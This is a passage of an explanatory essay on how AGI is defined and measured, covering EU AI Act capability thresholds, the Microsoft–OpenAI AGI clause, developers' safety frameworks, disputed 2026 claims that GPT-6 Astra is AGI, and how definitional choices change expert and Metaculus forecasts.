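Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But by their own figures GPT-4o falls just short, while a much smaller DeepSeek model trained for reasoning passes. GPT-3.5 Turbo could write letters, translate and explain recipes, but it fails at every threshold in the table. The test requires breadth at a high level, so it can exclude a model that does many things fairly badly. Such a model may still need to be covered by the Act's basic rules, which are mostly about documentation and copyright.

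For the second test, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines scores on several benchmarks. It takes the weights from the first principal component of the scores of more than 30 models. Its example uses four benchmarks, each scored between 0 and 1.

| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many fields | 2.60 |
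| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's overall score, the evaluator multiplies each result by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. A regulator would choose a borderline model and use its overall score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, and its score sets the threshold at 0.99. To save money, evaluators would stop early if a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro or did poorly on the science and mathematics tests.

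A model that got 65% on all four tests would score 1.35 and count as having high-impact capabilities. One with full marks in mathematics and 40% on the other three would score only 0.19, so the formula measures breadth as well as capability. ESM3, a protein model that can't answer written questions, would score nothing on it, even if the Commission classed the model as general-purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that programming tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

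Official tests also change developers' incentives, because companies normally want high scores but a low one would spare them work. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the fear of looking incompetent to discourage companies from scoring low on purpose. They would also let the regulator's result override the company's if the regulator got much better performance with the same methods. They recommend replacing saturated tests and updating the thresholds every six months.

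Some systemic risks depend on neither capability nor generality. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection, proposes measuring how widely people use a model. A mediocre model with a slight bias can do a lot of harm if hundreds of millions of people rely on it.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI as defined in its charter. That definition refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't list the jobs or set a test. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would lose.

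The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than generality, but it also depends on prices and competition. If two companies built equally capable systems and started a price war, neither might earn much. A narrow system that was extremely good at trading shares could meet the definition. And because the systems only had to be *capable* of generating the money, the companies could still have disagreed over profit forecasts.

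In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but the announcement gave the panel no definition to apply. The companies also made fewer of their contract terms depend on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI, while its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

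OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The companies replaced the AGI trigger for payments with a date, which is very hard to dispute, though it doesn't measure AI progress.

### Duties that don't depend on AGI

Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid the problem by naming particular dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during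 development for a model that reaches Critical.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't have to decide whether the model was AGI, or even whether it had definitely crossed the threshold.

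This kind of threshold can apply to a protein model as easily as to a chatbot, because the model's breadth doesn't matter. But it doesn't cover dangers that aren't on the list. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, for instance, and the 2025 version dropped that category. A generally competent model may also cross a threshold after the evaluators have finished, if it learns new skills quickly or a customer gives it a better harness. These frameworks are largely promises that the companies made themselves and can rewrite.

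Laws can combine a computing threshold with a list of harms. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). It does not cover small specialised models, even dangerous ones.

Schwab and colleagues examined binding rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Most of these rules don't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. A court can apply a ban on making fake intimate images without knowing how capable or general the software is. But it usually can't act until somebody has misused the system, which is too late if the misuse causes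 a pandemic.

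## Has AGI arrived under any of the definitions?

In September 2026, two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Astra does very well on one hard test of learning but falls well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He let users decide whether Astra qualified, but TechRepublic quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened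 that way. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Brockman's own threshold is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the "AGI era" to computer use, which would greatly increase a system's breadth. But when the Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning, Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, even by writing itself notes. This standard is closer to general competence. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which adds a required level of performance. A system could meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

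Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He credited Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems that OpenAI had trained it on, and said 400,000 more Nvidia chips were on the way, according to the Free Press Journal. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web reports in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

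Huang had said much the same in March, but that time he was answering a question that included a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI in this sense already existed, according to Fortune (2026). The definition is odd because hardly any people could do this either, but somebody could at least check whether such a company exists. By August, he was calling AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot.

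The AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, examined both executives' statements on 10 September. It found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

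For some of these tests, there was no evidence about Astra itself. For the imitation game, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. A similar confusion arose over mathematics. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The society warns that an ability OpenAI has demonstrated with several systems is not necessarily an ability of Astra.

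### Astra's results, definition by definition

The table uses only results for the original Astra, because the September claims were about that model and outsiders have tested it on unfamiliar tasks. It is no longer the strongest model. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark figures for the newer models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) all come from the companies that made them.

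| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, by Anthropic's figures; no GDPval score at launch | Not met |
| Breadth across cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Matching a well-educated adult in ten domains | No published score on the ten domains | Not tested |
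| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Learning new games about as efficiently as people do | 99.9% if it keeps its reasoning between moves, 62.7% in the standard harness | Met, in the first harness |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks in general (ARC Prize's definition of AGI) | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can | Small games only | Not tested |
| Marcus–Brundage test | At least eight of ten set tasks | Results that bear on one or two of the tasks | Not tested |

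The verdict that Astra doesn't meet the economic definition is the most secure of the five. The Remote Labor Index covers only some kinds of freelance work, so Astra may well do better in other jobs. But the charter's definition refers to "most" work, including physical work, and Astra produced acceptable work on fewer than a quarter of the index's projects, which people do entirely on a computer. Using Fable 5.2 instead wouldn't change the verdict, because its 41.3% is still less than half. The verdict is less secure if the charter covers only office work, because nobody has measured Astra on a representative sample of it.

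The gap in the second row would be fairly easy to fill. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. Whether Astra would get any depends partly on whether the examiner accepts Brockman's view that notes count as memory.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The Marcus–Brundage test comes from a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

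Several of the tasks are things an educated person can do or soon learn, such as following the plot of a new film or novel, writing a short biography without making anything up, and learning to play a new video game within hours. Others require professional skill: writing a legal brief with no invented cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. The remaining three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel.

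Astra has done things that resemble two of these tasks. It learned ARC's games, though they are tiny compared with commercial games, and it formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, though the task requires converting any proof the system is given. An unsigned blog post, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus thinks Astra satisfies only one or two of the ten criteria. This report is second-hand and does not replace a judged trial of all ten tasks.

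Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The consultancy says he helped develop the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted the debate to a list with several items that look more like superintelligence.

The accusation is unfair about the timing, because the bet dates from 2024, before either the ten-domain definition or Astra. It is more justified about the difficulty. A system that did all seven ordinary and professional tasks perfectly would still need one more, which would require work of prize-winning quality. Almost everyone would fail this test, so passing it would be impressive evidence of AGI, but failing it shows very little, at least if AGI means matching an ordinary person.

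### The claim that it had already happened

Some academics thought AI had reached the human level well before Astra. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it has in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of their argument, along with philosophers' replies.

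They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that people are generally intelligent and that we recognise this in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. They argue that if we judge machines in the same way, today's language models qualify, because the models converse like people, perform like experts in some fields, and have already given us more evidence than we ask of any person.

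The comment then answers several objections, including that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. Daniel Story, one of the respondents, notices that this changes the standard. The comment defined AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling their movements, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition. The word "almost" in the definition leaves room to make an exception for movement, but then somebody has to decide which other abilities are optional.

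Another objection is that a child learns a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs an enormous amount of data. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true of capability at chess, but if you needed one of them to master an unfamiliar game by next summer, you would pick the faster learner. Their answer therefore works if AGI means breadth, but not if it means general competence, which includes learning unfamiliar tasks quickly.

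The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence. A gigantic table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin says we have extra evidence about people, because we know they produce their answers with brains like our own. He compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not once you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

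Good behaviour can be evidence of intelligence, but Maudlin's table shows that it can't be the *definition*. The strength of the evidence depends on the test. Stored answers could plausibly explain a high score on an old law exam, but they are a much less plausible explanation for success at a game whose rules the developers had never seen.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the comment conflates benchmark scores with the flexibility that "AGI" originally implied. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often matched people's, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently. The finding is relevant because a system that can't tell when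 it is guessing is risky to rely on in an unfamiliar situation, although the experiment tested older models.

Other parts of their reply are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a small economic effect doesn't necessarily mean that AI lacks ability. They also treat economic definitions as a later weakening of AGI, though Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about machines that could take over people's work.

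### One claim under six approaches

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, sets out a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sceptical position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. It then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess, under all six, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

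| Approach | What counts as an achievement | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a set of tasks | Yes |
| Economic | Doing people's jobs, better or more cheaply | Undecided without evidence of labour substitution |
| Capability levels, as in Levels of AGI | A position on a scale of performance and breadth | No |
| Psychometric, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | A profile of human mental abilities | No |
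| Skill acquisition, as in Chollet's work | Efficient learning of new tasks | No |
| Sceptical | Nothing | Declines to answer |

DAF-AGI also rates how well each definition would serve as a public standard. It uses five criteria: whether the definition can be turned into a test, demands generality, makes clear if the system must act autonomously, specifies whom the system has to match, and keeps the same meaning over time. Each rating is low, partial or high, and by design there is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may change it, who profits from a positive verdict and who certifies it.

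The performance family is the only one under which AGI counts as having arrived, but the preprint rates it "partial" for testability, "low" on the next three criteria, and unstable over time. Under a performance definition, whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. A company could announce AGI because its model passes forty tests and leave out the forty it fails. The economic family, represented by OpenAI's charter, gets "partial" on all five criteria.

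These verdicts have limited authority. Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them, and acknowledges that this is a demonstration that still needs independent scorers. The claim was also written for the exercise. Its stated reason, "outperforms an adult on many tasks", is roughly what the performance family requires, so a "yes" under that family's definitions was almost guaranteed.

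The evidence is also out of date. For skill acquisition, the preprint cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC's puzzles in 2025. Newer models have scored far higher, so the verdict on skill acquisition is the one most worth revisiting.

### Which disagreements could testing settle?

Musser interviewed three researchers after Astra's release. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet and would learn much better than people do from much less reading. Goertzel has been using Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

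Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about all of Astra's test results and still disagree about AGI. Agüera y Arcas asks for generality and accepts a low level of ability, while Bach asks for efficient learning, so further benchmarks will not settle their disagreement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the Nature comment, similarly concludes that the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

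Other disagreements are about facts. An examiner could give Astra the full set of tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, or repeat the experiment on news sources to see whether newer models are still overconfident. It would take longer to learn whether skill at small games carries over to a job. A firm could give a model and a newly hired accountant the same six months of work, with the same files and the same colleagues to ask, and compare their mistakes. The results would give people who now disagree about Astra's general competence good reason to change their minds.

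No such trial would settle whether AGI has to include physical work, whether it has to set its own goals, or how much work counts as "most". People have to choose, though evidence can influence the choice. If systems that never set their own goals did nearly every job well, fewer people would probably insist that AGI requires autonomy. Maudlin's objection is harder to resolve with such evidence, because he said that output alone, however good, could not persuade him that a machine was intelligent. He thinks the useful research would be into how models produce their answers.

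Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can agree on a specific test and each predict the result. If their predictions differ, they disagree about what the system can do, and they can run the test. If their predictions match and they still disagree, they are arguing about what "AGI" means.

A claim that AGI has arrived is easier to assess when the person making it defines AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines it for his purposes as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Among other hard assignments, he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, apparently without any public instructions, and it worked first time. His verdict was "almost", because the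 model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These were one enthusiast's informal trials, but a reader who disagrees can at least say whether the problem is the definition or the evidence.

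## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Two people who expect the same progress in AI can give dates decades apart for "AGI" if they define it differently. This effect is hard to measure because people who prefer different definitions usually disagree about other things too. The best evidence comes from a survey that randomly split one pool of researchers into groups and gave each group a differently worded question.

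### One survey, two dates

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labour" (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

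High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

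By these definitions, high-level machine intelligence shouldn't come before machines can do every occupation. Being a surgeon is a long and complicated task, but still a task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the researchers' forecast put high-level machine intelligence 69 years earlier. The researchers were randomly assigned one question or the other, so the two groups probably held similar views about AI, and the gap must come mainly from the questions.

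The same thing happened in every round of the survey. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

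Eight years of AI progress moved the first date forward by 19 years. Changing the question moved it by at least 56. (The latest answers are already old. Researchers gave them in December 2024, only about 10% of those invited took part, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.)

The gap also depends on which probability one reports. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

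### Why did the wording matter so much?

Part of the gap is probably a **framing effect**, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. For example, the 2023 survey asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is about a quarter of the gap between tasks and occupations.

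The earlier questions may have had a similar effect. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation is likely to make people give a later date. The other group first considered four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

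But some respondents may have thought the two questions were about different events. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, suggests that "task" makes people think of something narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation includes responsibilities that nobody has written down. If so, the later date reflects a real difference in difficulty, because being a good waiter, for example, takes more than doing what the job description lists. Respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

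Or they may have ignored the survey's instruction about adoption. This is an easy mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes it too when it describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", even though the survey's wording rules out the deployment requirement.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. The post proposes asking some people both questions, which would at least show how many stand by both dates after seeing them together.

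The 2116 forecast is also less reliable than it looks. Half the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers went no further than 2073. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Every curve eventually reaches 100%, even if the person doubts that full automation will ever happen.

Analysts have tried to combine the two sets of answers. One method gives a date of 2073, while AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range from 2048 to 2103. Giving a range is more honest than quoting only 2047, as most people do. But if the two groups had different events in mind, a date in between is not a forecast of either event.

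### Any, most or all

The same forecast of AI progress can give different dates for AGI, depending on the definition. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will reach the level of a human expert in mathematics in 2027, in office work in 2029 and in running a household in 2035. Her date for AGI is 2027 if any one of these is enough, 2029 if AGI requires most of them, and 2035 if it requires all three.

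If we add a fourth ability, which she expects in 2040, "any" still gives 2027. "Most" now means three out of four, so its date moves from 2029 to 2035, and "all" moves to 2040. Adding a requirement to an "all" definition can delay the date but never bring it forward.

Uncertainty can make the forecast date for passing every test later than the date for any single test. The chance of passing them all by some year can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest one. If three tests each have a 95% chance of being passed by 2028 and the fourth has a 40% chance, the chance of passing all four is at most 40%, and 34% if the tests are independent. Even if the tests are equally hard, four independent tests with an 80% chance each have only a 41% chance of all being passed.

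Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, runs two well-known questions of this kind. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the tests for "weakly general" AI, and Longterm Wiki reproduces the opening criteria for the "first general" AI. The dates come from Metaculus's list of questions in late July 2026.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
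| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | At least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
| Other tests | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
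| One unified system? | Yes | Yes |
| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 |

A Winograd schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to that can be answered only with knowledge of the world, such as what "it" means in "The cat didn't fit in the basket because it was too small."

The two questions set different levels of capability, and the second also requires physical work. A system that did every office job superbly but couldn't use a screwdriver would not meet its criteria. The 2032 date is therefore not a forecast of when AI will transform accountancy.

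The forecast for the earlier question now depends on its hardest test. When a user of another forecasting site opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025. The question was still open when that day passed, and the forecast date is now almost three years later, even though AI has improved enormously. Better mathematics no longer brings the date closer, because the SAT stopped being an obstacle long ago.

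People disagree about which of the four tests is the main obstacle. One trader in that market bet against weak AGI because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test, because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the machine fail. Companies have little commercial reason to build a chatbot that passes for a person or masters a game from 1984, so the date may partly depend on when someone decides to try.

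### Forecasting milestones instead of AGI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids much of this by forecasting narrower milestones. The main one is the **automated coder**, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

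This concept focuses on capability in a single field. It compares what a company would lose without its engineers to what it would lose without AI, which makes it easier to meet than many people assume. Suppose a company would keep 60% of its output with AI and no engineers, and 50% with engineers and no AI. This would satisfy a literal reading of the definition, even though the AI couldn't replace everything the engineers do. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) nevertheless presents the milestone as the full automation of software engineering. The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company has to choose between its engineers and AI.

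Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

A broader milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", requires a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One forecaster, commenting under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), expects the automated coder a little sooner than Lifland does and the broader milestone a little later. Which of the two has "shorter timelines" therefore depends on the milestone. The commenter in effect expects the step from capability in one field to expert-level breadth to take longer than Lifland expects.

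### A demanding definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its spring 2026 round asked about AGI under one of the strictest definitions in use. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

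The definition allows a system some gaps within an occupation but requires it to cover every occupation. It is more lenient on cost than the AI Impacts survey. A system that did everything very well but cost three times as much as a person could count as AGI under this definition, but not as high-level machine intelligence under the survey's.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

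News reports can easily lose the assumption. If there is a 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point lies halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, or at roughly 2057. (This is only a rough figure, since it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

Even the institute's post describes the event in two ways. A footnote summarises it as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires a higher level of performance but less breadth than the full definition.

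### Comparing forecasts from different people

The forecasts are 2028 for the automated coder, 2032 for Metaculus, 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2050 for the institute's AGI. This 22-year range doesn't show how much time stricter definitions add, because different people made the forecasts at different times, and some of them were more impressed by recent progress than others.

Forecasters may also differ in skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. A late forecast for AGI may therefore reflect forecasters' caution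 as well as a strict definition.

The same problem affects surveys that seem to show AGI has arrived. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside the systems' training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. This definition is much looser than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the survey was also small and asked different people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the wording.

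Comparing forecasts from the same group is safer. The institute's panel also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. This gap comes mostly from the difference between the events, since the software tasks require high capability in a single field and AGI requires expert performance across all office work.

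The effect of definitions can be even clearer in one person's forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that another ten years or more will pass before AI actually does half of those jobs. His answer to when AI will take over office work could therefore be 2034 or about 2044, depending on whether the question is about ability or adoption.

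### Writing a question that somebody can settle

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. The forecasting question therefore has to specify the tasks, the level of performance, the success rate, the cost, the harness and the judge. The examples below do this for each of the three concepts, using invented figures.

| | Capability | Breadth | General competence |
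|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 unpublished software faults that take a skilled newcomer about eight hours each | 1,000 text-based tasks drawn at random from a 2025 list of occupations | 20 small jobs that examiners invent after the model's release |
| Level | The software's maintainers accept the repair | An experienced worker would accept the result | The median result of human beginners after a week's practice |
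| Success rate | 80% of attempts | 80% of attempts on each of at least 900 tasks | At least 18 of the 20 jobs |
| Cost | No more than the newcomer's pay | No more than the worker's pay | No more than a beginner's pay, including the practice |
| Harness | One product on public sale, with the same settings throughout | The same | The same, with its usual memory between sessions |
| Judge | Two maintainers who don't know who wrote the repair | Three people in the occupation, with the same precaution | Examiners with no stake in the result |

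Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring breadth in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success on most such tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. That would not necessarily mean AGI, because the standard was "minimally sufficient quality", far below the 90th percentile, and the list left out everything a language model couldn't attempt in text.

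The breadth question in the table states two percentages because a single average could hide complete failure at some of the tasks.

Either the harness or the cost can change whether a system meets a definition. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have met a 90% threshold in one harness but not in the other, and its run in the standard harness exceeded even the Forecasting Research Institute's generous cost limit.

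Choosing the judge needs as much care as choosing the tasks. A credible statement from the developer that its system meets the criteria can settle the harder Metaculus question, which saves the expense of a trial but relies on a company with a stake in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute lets its own panel decide, so forecasters are predicting what the panel will conclude, which may differ from what happens. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error over a question of this type. Whoever writes the question should also name the people who will run and pay for the test, and say what happens if its answer key turns out to be wrong.

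General competence is the hardest of the three to ask about, because developers can train on a set of jobs once it has been used in a test. The examiners therefore need a new set for every test, and they have to try it on human beginners first. Otherwise, a model could appear to have improved only because the new jobs were easier.
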